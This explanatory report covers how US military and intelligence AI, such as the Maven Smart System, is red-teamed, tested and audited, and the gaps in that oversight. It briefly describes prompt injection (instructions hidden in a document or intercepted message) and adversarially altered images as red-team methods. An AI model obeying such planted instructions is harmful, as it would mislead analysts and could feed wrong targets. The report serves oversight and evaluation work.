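# Red-teaming and independent audit of military and intelligence AI systems

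## What is being evaluated, and what red-teaming, testing and auditing mean

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to identify objects in imagery, sort reports, plan operations and propose targets. They need to know whether these systems work, how they fail, and whether an enemy could make them fail. The US military calls this work as a whole test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which means checking that a system meets its specification and does its job in use. Red-teaming contributes to TEVV by having people try to break a plan or a system. An independent audit provides a check on all this work by having someone who neither built nor runs the system examine it against stated criteria. Much military AI runs on classified networks, where outside researchers normally can't buy access or publish results as they can with a commercial chatbot, so evaluation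 depends heavily on which insiders do the testing and what they may examine.

### The tools

Image-recognition systems use computer-vision models, trained on many labelled images, to find and label vehicles, ships or launchers in satellite photographs or drone video. The best-known American example comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how Maven's models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box on the user's screen. Such models are attractive because satellites collect far more imagery than analysts can review. The explainer quotes a 2022 estimate by a satellite company's technology chief that one analyst would need 85 years to look through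 a single day of the firm's imagery.

Those boxes are one input to the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for combining intelligence and proposing targets. "Maven" is strictly the wider programme, which includes the recognition models, but people often use the name for the platform. Palantir, a data-analysis company, develops the platform, which Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, describes as government property. The platform takes in drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command's version drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024. It produces a single map with labelled objects and, for a target that the user selects, a ranking of the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, with the distance, fuel and time to strike for each. Analysts are supposed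 to confirm or reject the labels. A user then chooses a weapon, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

The published figures for Maven mostly measure output. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS, and officials put the total at more than 2,000 after 96 hours. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq-war cell with a staff of more than 2,000. These figures don't measure how often Maven's labels are right. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate.

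The human part of the sequence can also shrink. In *Special Report*, written for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan relays an example from Palantir in which the software sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead told her that a human stays in the loop and that each military decides, within the law, how much to automate. Human approval can therefore mean that an analyst studied the video for ten minutes or that a pilot glanced at a symbol. The second case risks automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Training is one defence against it, and in early 2026 U.S. Army instructors were developing an eight-hour course for the soldiers who operate Maven.

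General language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are the newest addition. Their makers train them on web text, books and computer code, and not for any particular military task. A former technology chief of Maven has explained that analysts using the programme can talk to the models in ordinary language, and use them to look for patterns across thousands of past detections and to help develop courses of action. The models' mistakes are harder to score than a wrong label on a lorry, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the most important report.

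### Frontier models on classified networks

Companies call their most capable general models frontier models. Anthropic's Claude was the first of these on US classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would supply Claude there, and Claude ran Maven's language functions until a dispute over limits on its use led the Pentagon to look for other suppliers. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with other companies.

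The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes the AI company xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, a start-up called Reflection, and Oracle. The official release, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists all eight. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* counts seven, leaving out Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) explains that the morning's release named seven companies and the Pentagon's technology office added Oracle a few hours later. Several of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so the agreements do not provide eight rival chatbots.

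The agreements cover what the Pentagon calls Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are grades for cloud computing environments. Level 5 holds sensitive but unclassified data, Level 6 holds secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. Some of the eight contracts were still unfinished on the day of the announcement, and the Pentagon gave no dates for deployment.

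By September the models were in use, at least on Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who estimated that the move away from Anthropic was about 90 per cent complete and said that the Maven work had moved months before. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Michael was responsible for the switch, and users' preferences and a model's speed do not show that its answers are correct. Use was wider on the unclassified side, where GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial models, had drawn 1.3 million users in its first five months.

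Evaluators still need to ask whether Maven works. Cameron Stanley (2026), who heads the Pentagon AI office that runs it, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the question was "not whether it works, but rather how it can be scaled", and cited the war with Iran as evidence.

The names of these bodies have changed, which can confuse readers of the documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since an executive order of September 2025; a full change of name needs an act of Congress. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and on 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions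 about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term marks no technical milestone. It also leaves existing regulations unchanged. The office's website now lists only its head and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm to Vincent who directs Maven.

### What "red team" means

The term "red team" covers three different jobs, so an office can truthfully say it has a red team without ever having tested an AI model.

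In its older military sense, a red team is a group assigned to challenge an organisation's plans and beliefs as an enemy or a sceptic would. Its members might ask what would happen to a strike campaign that relies on Maven if the enemy filled the area with decoys. They produce an argument, and they need access to the plan and the people who wrote it more than to software.

A cyber red team attacks a network as a hostile hacker would, under rules of engagement agreed beforehand, and reports the weaknesses that let it in. In AI red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make an AI system fail, leak information or misbehave, so that its owners can record and fix the faults. A tester might alter a picture slightly so that the system mislabels it, or hide instructions in a document that a language model will read, which is called prompt injection.

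Cyber red teams and AI red teams have had surprisingly little to do with each other. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers noted a team exploiting an AI component, while all of the AI papers did but reported none of the groundwork of a network attack, such as settling the terms of the exercise or scanning for weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge because a real attacker goes for the weakest point, whether that is a model or a login page. Their opponents argue that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own procedures for reporting faults, and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field.

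The case for merging looks strong for a platform like Maven, because its models sit inside layers of ordinary software and depend on many data feeds. But that case mainly concerns attackers, and many failures can happen without an attacker.

Flaws that red-teaming finds in a model can also be harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, which engineers can often repair with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues observe that slightly altered pictures can still fool image classifiers after more than a decade of research. An AI red team may therefore find a fault that nobody knows how to repair, and someone in command then has to accept it, restrict the tool or add another check around it.

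### Testing, audit, assurance and authority to operate

Suppose a tool marks missile launchers in drone video. Security reviewers check who can log in, how the software protects its data and whether it contains known vulnerabilities, and they find no problems. An official then signs an authority to operate, the formal decision that a system is secure enough to run on a government network. In its first week of use, the tool labels grain lorries as launchers. The security review was sound, but nobody on it was assigned to test whether the tool could tell launchers from other vehicles.

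A test's result depends on the mix of pictures the testers use. Suppose the contract requires 95 of every 100 boxes the tool draws around launchers to be right. The developer tries it on 1,000 pictures of launchers and 1,000 of lorries. It marks 950 of the launchers and, wrongly, 20 of the lorries, so 98 per cent of its boxes are right and it passes. A unit then uses the tool in a district with 20 launchers and 2,000 lorries. At the same error rates, it marks 19 launchers and 40 lorries, so about two boxes in three are wrong. The share of wrong boxes rises because launchers are rarer on real roads than in the developer's pictures.

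That gap is one reason armed forces separate developmental testing from operational testing. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes developmental testing as checking that a design meets its technical specification and the contract. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of ordinary users under conditions as close as possible to combat. For the imagined tool, operational testers would measure how tired analysts handle 59 boxes, 40 of them wrong. They would also want a human baseline, the score that trained people reach on the same video without the tool, because a tool that scores poorly may still do better than they do.

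With aircraft, the Air Force ran the two kinds of test one after the other, and a system that failed operational testing went back to the engineers. In 2023 the National Academies' committee concluded that this sequence does not suit AI. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data, so developers have to retrain them repeatedly. Each retrained model is in effect a new system to test, and an earlier version's pass is weak evidence about it. The committee also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and it cited Project Maven as a capability that the service had added to a major system after fielding, outside the usual acquisition route. In March 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary directed that the Maven Smart System become a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget.

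An auditor of the launcher tool would start with the test record and ask who chose the pictures, whether the tested version is the one in the field, and whether anyone left failures out of the report. All of this work should produce assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system will behave as required in its intended use. That confidence applies only to a particular use, so evidence that the tool finds launchers in a desert does not show that it can find them in a city.

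Security testing is easily mistaken for a full evaluation. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's list of tools for unclassified work after months of security testing. Such testing helps establish whether the product protects the data that people type into it, but provides little evidence of whether its summary of a supply plan is correct. A longer security review would not fill that gap. Stanley has said that an authority to operate can take up to 18 months and that his department is reviewing the process, as ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports. Newer AI companies say that the wait for secret and top-secret networks has already dropped to less than three months.

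### Who evaluates, and for whom

Evaluators also differ in what they stand to lose from a bad result. In a first-party evaluation, the builder tests its own product. It knows the system best and has the most reason to want a pass. In a second-party evaluation, the customer does the testing. For example, the office buying the launcher tool runs its own trials before paying for the tool or fielding it. The customer wants a tool that works, but its budget and reputation may also be tied to the purchase. A third-party evaluator belongs to neither side and does not depend on either for its next contract.

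These categories are harder to apply within government. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, took charge of producing Maven's computer-vision models in 2022, so any test it ran on them would have been a builder's test, even though the agency is a public body and not a vendor. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the Pentagon testing office) to oversee weapons testing independently of the officials who buy the weapons. The office is a third party to the programme, but its director works for the same secretary of defence as the buyers. Federally funded research centres, non-profit bodies that do technical work for the US government under rules meant to limit conflicts of interest, are more removed but still depend on government money. It is more useful to ask who can cut such an evaluator's funds or stop its report than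 to argue over which party it is.

### Who may look

An independent evaluator can do little without access to the system, and classification can restrict that access. The United States classifies information by the harm that its release could do: confidential for damage to national security, secret for serious damage, and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force told industry in August 2026 that hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions and that their outdated programs contribute to high error rates and frequent overclassification. In October the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI tools to help with classification.

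To read classified material, a person needs a clearance, which means the government has vetted them to a given level, and a need to know, which means their duties require that particular information. Access to the most sensitive sources and programmes is further limited to compartments, closed groups that admit people by name. An auditor of the launcher tool might hold a top-secret clearance and a signed order to examine the software, yet still be outside the compartment that protects one of the sensors feeding it. She could then count the mislabelled lorries without being able to find out whether that sensor was the cause.

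## Who evaluates AI inside the US Defense Department

If the Army buys the launcher-marking tool and connects it to Maven, five groups might examine it before soldiers use it: the contractor's engineers, the programme office that buys it, the Army's test command, the Pentagon testing office and the Pentagon AI office. A waiver board can excuse it from some of their requirements. Most of the five groups can report a bad result but cannot stop the Army from fielding the tool.

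### From contractor to field

The contractor tests the tool first. Its engineers pick the pictures, run the trials and report to company managers, who lose a sale if they hold the product back. For commercial language models, this may also be the main test. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the Pentagon relies on vendors to assess their own products and on benchmarks the vendors provide. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

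The programme office then decides whether to accept what the company delivers. Its manager oversees developmental testing and can send a faulty product back, so a tool that tests badly is easiest to stop at this point. But the manager's job is to field the system on time, and the manager's superiors want the same. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would replace its program executive officers, who supervise groups of programmes, with "portfolio acquisition executives". Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes him as saying the aim was "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning that the department would accept more purchases that go wrong so that troops get equipment sooner.

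Maven's programme office is part of the Pentagon AI office. An anonymous source told Vincent in November 2026 that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the programme and that several other senior posts were empty.

Next, the Army Test and Evaluation Command has ordinary soldiers use the tool and writes an evaluation. The Air Force has a similar operational test centre. These agencies report to their service's leaders rather than to the programme manager, so the manager can't soften their findings. The leaders can still accept the faults identified in a critical report and field the tool.

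Testers have more influence if they are involved before the design is settled. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department's policies call for involving testers in acquisition planning, testing in repeated rounds and continually collecting users' views. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In a letter that the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026) published in August, members of the House and Senate armed services committees wrote that the department had not yet acted on any of them.

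The Pentagon testing office reviews the services' test plans and writes its own assessment, which can contradict theirs. Its director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. For a major weapons programme, the law requires the director to approve the test plan in writing before operational testing begins, and the programme cannot go beyond a first, limited production run until that testing is complete. But the director cannot forbid a service to field a system. These requirements also suit aircraft and missiles better than software, which has no production run. The office oversees only the programmes on its oversight list, so it would review the launcher tool only if the tool were on that list.

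The Pentagon AI office is awkwardly placed to evaluate the tool, because it runs Maven, the platform the tool would feed. Its responsible-AI staff develop the department's methods for governing and assuring AI and, according to Kane and Chaudhry, have taken on the assurance role in practice. They began building clearer test processes in spring 2026, then lost colleagues to a resignation buyout and a return-to-office order. Neither the department's AI strategy of January 2026 nor the presidential memorandum of June gives them a veto over fielding. The official who signs the authority to operate can refuse to sign it, but that decision is based on security.

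### The cut to the testing office

Congress created the testing office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), allowed the office 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It set a seven-day deadline for sending layoff notices and ending contractor support, and put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, in charge.

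Published accounts of the cut differ widely. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* gave a fall from 94 employees to 45. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* put the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts, and the lawmakers' letter put it at about 74 per cent of staff. Congress asked for an audit, and the tables in the result, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), add another count. The figures measure different things:

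| What the figure counts | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on staff, civilian and military (Defense One) | 94 | 45 (30 civilians, 15 military) | 52% |
| Authorised civilian posts, filled or vacant (Breaking Defense) | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian posts (Breaking Defense) | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian posts, adding up the office's separate areas (GAO) | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 | 66%, later 49% |

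"Nearly 100 civilian posts" refers to the drop from 126 authorised posts, 20 of which were vacant, to 30. The lawmakers' figure of 74 per cent is close to the reductions in civilian posts, but they don't give its base in their letter, and none of these counts gives exactly that figure. The number 45 refers to 30 civilians plus 15 service members in May 2025, but to 45 civilian posts by January 2026, after a partial recovery.

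Two discrepancies remain in the staffing figures. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians among the 94 staff, well short of 106 filled posts. The areas in GAO's table add up to only 89 of the 126 authorised posts. By every count, the order still removed more than half of the office.

The lawmakers put the budget cut at almost 80 per cent, and in his memo Hegseth promised savings of more than $300 million a year. Together, these figures imply an earlier budget of somewhat under $400 million. The memo includes no calculation, and in August 2026 the lawmakers were still asking who had made one. A year earlier, Quade had acknowledged to Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had taken part in the internal review.

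The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. (GAO's year-by-year table shows that 173 is the number left after the removals, though Breaking Defense gives it as the number before them.) Some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight, so lack of staff does not explain the whole fall.

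The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. They named electronic warfare as one gap in expertise. Ending contractor support also interrupted access to test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, manages that data for the department. GAO also reports that the office lost secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

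Some of the losses directly affect AI. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The cyber assessment programme fell from ten civilian posts to five, then recovered to nine, while the land warfare area fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who had ranked roughly level with two-star generals in disputes with the services. More junior officials took over those roles in addition to their own work.

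Fast-track purchases are another weak point. The Pentagon uses the "middle tier of acquisition" to field new equipment without the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 the testing office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, and by February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, Military Times reports. Action officers feared that the services could use this route to avoid testing that the law would otherwise require. The law setting out the office's duties does not mention the route, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

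GAO's evidence supports a finding of increased risk, but it doesn't identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault that a larger office would have caught. The warnings come mostly from action officers, who have an interest in a bigger office, but the staffing figures and the shorter list don't depend on their opinion. The department could have tested their claims with its own analysis. Congress gave it 60 days from the 2026 appropriations act to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not reported by May. By 31 July the office's website no longer carried its unclassified annual reports, which had let the public see its findings on major weapons.

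The department argued that the office repeated work done elsewhere. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes the department's claim that the cut would remove "redundancy in the defense acquisition system". A former senior defence official told Defense One that the services run the tests and write the first evaluations, so shrinking the office that writes a second assessment is unlikely to make equipment less safe. A change in testing standards would be more concerning, but the order did not seem to make one.

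That argument is reasonable for rifles and aircraft, which the services have tested for generations, but much weaker for AI. The National Academies' committee found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, so a second assessment would not duplicate an established first one. Within eight months of the cut, the department also gave a new board the power to waive test requirements.

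### The 30-day rule and the waiver board

Hegseth signed the department's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its users intend.

The strategy orders the department's AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and it makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. Kane and Chaudhry describe this as a requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days, but the wording is a little narrower, and a commander can wait longer without breaking the rule. Still, a company that needs three months to prepare a model for classified use is at a disadvantage when it bids, and testers who want a say before deployment have to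 plan on having only a month. Kane and Chaudhry think such haste will backfire because soldiers stop using tools when nobody has worked out how they fail.

The strategy also requires the AI office to track how quickly its priority projects deploy AI and how much people use the results, and to rank other projects across the department by speed and impact. Measures of use and "mission impact" will largely decide which projects keep their money. The only benchmark the strategy requires for a model's answers is one for "objectivity", which it links to the absence of ideological tuning. A project manager who spends two months finding out how often a model mistakes lorries for launchers will therefore look slow, and may get no credit for the finding under these measures.

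The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, alongside authorities to operate, contracting and hiring. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement or pass other obstacles up for an immediate decision. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

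The board could waive a departmental rule requiring a trial of the launcher tool with ordinary soldiers, unless a law requires the trial for that kind of programme. It could not waive the legal requirement for operational testing of major weapons. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or tell Congress about them. But under section 1061 of the 2026 defence act, the department must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, and include an unclassified statement of the reasons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

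Emil Michael, the under secretary who set up the board, has also overseen the AI office since August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. He and the deputy secretary receive the monthly progress reports on the strategy's seven priority projects. He therefore answers for the speed of deployment while supervising both the responsible-AI staff and the board that can lift test rules. Nothing suggests that he has misused this arrangement, but it gives testers no separate way to report bad news up the chain. The arrangement has not reliably produced speed either. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the priority projects.

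### What NSPM-11 assigns and leaves open

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, covers both the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It makes assurance one of four pillars of policy, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the conditions for which a system was intended. To apply that definition to the launcher tool, agencies would have to test it on roads and in weather missing from its training data.

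NSPM-11 names officials to write the assurance methods but not to carry out the tests, so Kane and Chaudhry are partly right to criticise it for giving no office responsibility for the work. They also criticise the memorandum for directing no money to assurance. They are wrong that it mandates deployment within a month. The 30-day figure comes from the January strategy, while NSPM-11 asks agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to revise their buying procedures within 120 days.

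It ordered two documents within 120 days, which put the deadline at 3 October 2026:

- The secretary of war, the Director of National Intelligence (who coordinates the US intelligence agencies) and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with guidance on baseline security practices.
- The secretary of war, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence must submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

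White House officials review both documents before publication, and the test methods need only be published "where appropriate". The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, so it has the expertise to judge whether an enemy could steal or corrupt a model. It has less obvious experience in judging whether a targeting tool helps a tired analyst in an Army command post. The memorandum mentions neither the Pentagon testing office nor the Pentagon AI office.

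The first of the two documents also emphasizes security. Its stated aim is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of critical AI systems, the standard goals of computer security. A tool could meet all three goals and still label grain lorries as launchers. The test methods could cover accuracy, but the memorandum doesn't specify which kinds of performance they must measure.

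The memorandum also does not specify who applies the methods to a particular system, whether that person must be independent of the programme, or who may refuse deployment after a bad result. It gives the duty to assure AI to the "national security enterprise", defined as the Department of War, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role. Every agency therefore has the duty, but no single official is accountable for all of it. The accountability pillar holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but that passage concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy. For the launcher tool, the NSA director might write the test while the Army or the AI office decided who ran it and what to do if the tool failed.

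The memorandum plans further capacity, including a reserve of outside experts and, if Congress funds it, a range for testing national security AI. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had 90 days to issue a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems. NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, its predecessor, as soon as the new memorandum took effect, so agencies lost the old rules before they had the new ones.

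### What Congress has ordered

Congress had already given the department instructions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the secretary of defense to set up a cross-functional team, drawn from many parts of the department, to produce one framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. It must also set out how the department may use other federal agencies' assessments in place of its own.

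The team was due by 1 June 2026. By 1 January 2027 the secretary must name "functional leads", organisations with enough expertise to set assessment standards in their own field. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the department must assess all its major AI systems with it by 1 January 2028. If companies and the AI office meet the 30-day target, several generations of models will reach classified networks before the framework exists.

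The team's membership also limits its independence. The head of the AI office leads it, so the official responsible for Maven will direct work on the standards for judging Maven. Its other members represent technology chiefs, AI leads, research officials and the services' buyers. The act does not name the Pentagon testing office or the services' operational test agencies as members, although the secretary may add them. Congress also made enabling "rapid development or procurement" a purpose of the team, a goal an independent auditor would not normally have.

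A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or other departmental work, and it affects a computer system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven would almost certainly qualify, but the launcher tool might not if 300 specialists used it to propose strikes. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful and consequential systems may have very few users, and they urge Congress to ask how the department will assess those. The definition also leaves out systems still in development, and the section does not require anyone to withdraw a deployed system that performs badly.

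Two neighbouring sections create bodies with less direct roles in testing. Section 1534 sets up a task force on AI sandboxes, isolated computing environments where staff can try out, test and develop AI without affecting live systems. Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must propose how the department should evaluate and govern advanced AI, including systems that approach human-level general ability, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet only three or four times before its report is due.

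In the same act, Congress tried to protect some existing testers. Section 904 requires the secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties, including contracts with federally funded research centres. Section 1507 bars him from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing unless he first sends Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August argued that GAO's audit showed he was not meeting the funding requirement.

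The department's new AI sandbox task force and AI steering committee were both due by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues wrote that, as of 30 June, no public material showed whether the steering committee existed, and that the act did not require the department to announce it. On 18 August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had established none of the three bodies. It is unconfirmed whether it has done so since. The department must brief Congress on the assessment team within 30 days of creating it, but can do so in private. In November, its spokespersons did not give Vincent an updated account of how the AI office was organised.

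Congress had not passed the 2027 defence act by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that members still had to negotiate a final text and that control of both chambers was about to change hands. The House draft would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and would require procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end the use of force. The Senate draft sets more detailed rules for such weapons. The drafts also contain provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. If those provisions stay in the final text, and units use them to report the launcher tool's mistakes, evaluators could compare test results with a record of failures in the field, which section 1533 does not require.

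## Who evaluates the AI tools of US intelligence agencies

The Pentagon testing office's strongest legal powers concern major weapons programmes. They don't apply to an intelligence agency's subscription to a language model that summarises intercepted messages overnight for its analysts. If the buyer is the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the tool is outside the Defense Department altogether. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the NSA belong to the department, but many of their AI tools are aids for analysts rather than weapons programmes.

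A mistake in such an aid can still lead to a strike. If an NGA model labels a lorry as a launcher, the label can reach Maven and become a proposed target. The summarising tool could do similar harm by omitting the only message that shows a family is in the building. Each agency largely decides for itself what to test and approve for tools like these.

### What Directive 505 requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set the main rules in an Intelligence Community Directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Each agency head names a chief AI officer, and each agency sets up its own process for deciding whether a tool suits a given use. The agency must test the tool for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or as often as it thinks necessary. It must also audit the tool periodically, in a way that lets its own personnel review and verify the results.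 The directive doesn't require the auditor to be independent of the people who built or run the system, so an agency could comply by having a summarising tool's own team check it once a year, provided that colleagues could verify the work.

Agency personnel, including red-teamers, may use "malicious techniques" against their agency's AI only if its chief AI officer has approved them in advance. Some control makes sense, because an unannounced attack could damage a live system or lead security staff to mistake the test for a real intrusion. But the chief AI officer also coordinates the buying, staffing and budgeting needed to adopt AI. A red team that wants to test whether a summarising tool obeys instructions planted in an intercepted message therefore needs approval from an official whose job includes getting such tools into use.

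The directive gives ODNI a good deal of information about what the agencies do, but no veto over a particular tool. Agencies must enter each model in a shared registry and report within three days any waiver they give themselves from the minimum risk-management practices. They must also give 30 days' notice before changing an AI system in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. ODNI's civil liberties officer can see the waivers, and reports to the director at least once a year. ODNI's chief AI officer can impose further restrictions on all the agencies after consulting a council of the agencies' chief AI officers.

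The directive also requires that analysts be able to challenge and reject a tool's recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, but an agency can omit the notice to protect its operations, sources or security. Without the notice, a Maven user might mistake a machine's label for an analyst's judgement.

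Three kinds of activity fall partly or wholly outside these rules. When an agency uses free public AI without modifying it, and on the same terms as anyone else, only the risk-management provisions apply. The directive doesn't cover AI that a department supplies to its intelligence staff for non-intelligence work outside intelligence networks, so a DIA employee could draft a travel form on GenAI.mil without triggering it. It also excludes tests that an agency runs to decide whether to buy a product, as long as the agency doesn't use the product in operations. This last exemption makes trials easier to arrange, but it also lets the agency choose how thoroughly to test a product before buying it.

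### What Congress requires

Congress had required the director of national intelligence to issue such rules by 22 December 2024, including minimum guidelines for evaluating the AI models that agencies build or buy (50 U.S.C. § 3334m). Avril Haines, then the director, signed Directive 505 about four weeks after that deadline and three days before the change of administration.

The statute is more specific than the directive about how evaluation might work. It suggests that the guidelines set conditions for retraining or retiring a model that performs badly, explain how agencies will enforce performance targets in contracts, and specify when to test a model's resistance to attack. It also suggests that they cover how agencies should audit models, "as necessary", and what types of documentation any auditor should receive. For the summarising tool, useful documentation would include the test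 messages, the model's answers, the version tested and a record of later changes.

Yet Congress introduced this list with the words "such as by", so the director can meet the requirement by other means. The statute does not define an auditor or require one from outside the agency. A right to documents is also weaker than a right to run the model, because an auditor with only the documents could check the agency's arithmetic but couldn't test the model on a new set of messages. ODNI's Directive 505 does not specify which documents an auditor must get, and it leaves standards for documenting training data to the intelligence community's chief data officer.

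The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, added two sections on intelligence AI. One of them, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025, archived online by ETO AGORA), requires every agency head to track and evaluate the performance of the AI the agency buys or builds. The evaluation must cover efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. The section sets no measures for these qualities and does not require the agency to report its results to Congress or ODNI.

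The same section could also help evaluators, because it orders the intelligence community's chief information officer to supply template contract terms on technical data rights and on reducing dependence on proprietary information. If an agency has no contractual right to learn how a vendor trained or changed a model, an auditor may be unable to explain a failure. However, agency heads only have to consider the terms, and a vendor in a strong bargaining position can refuse them.

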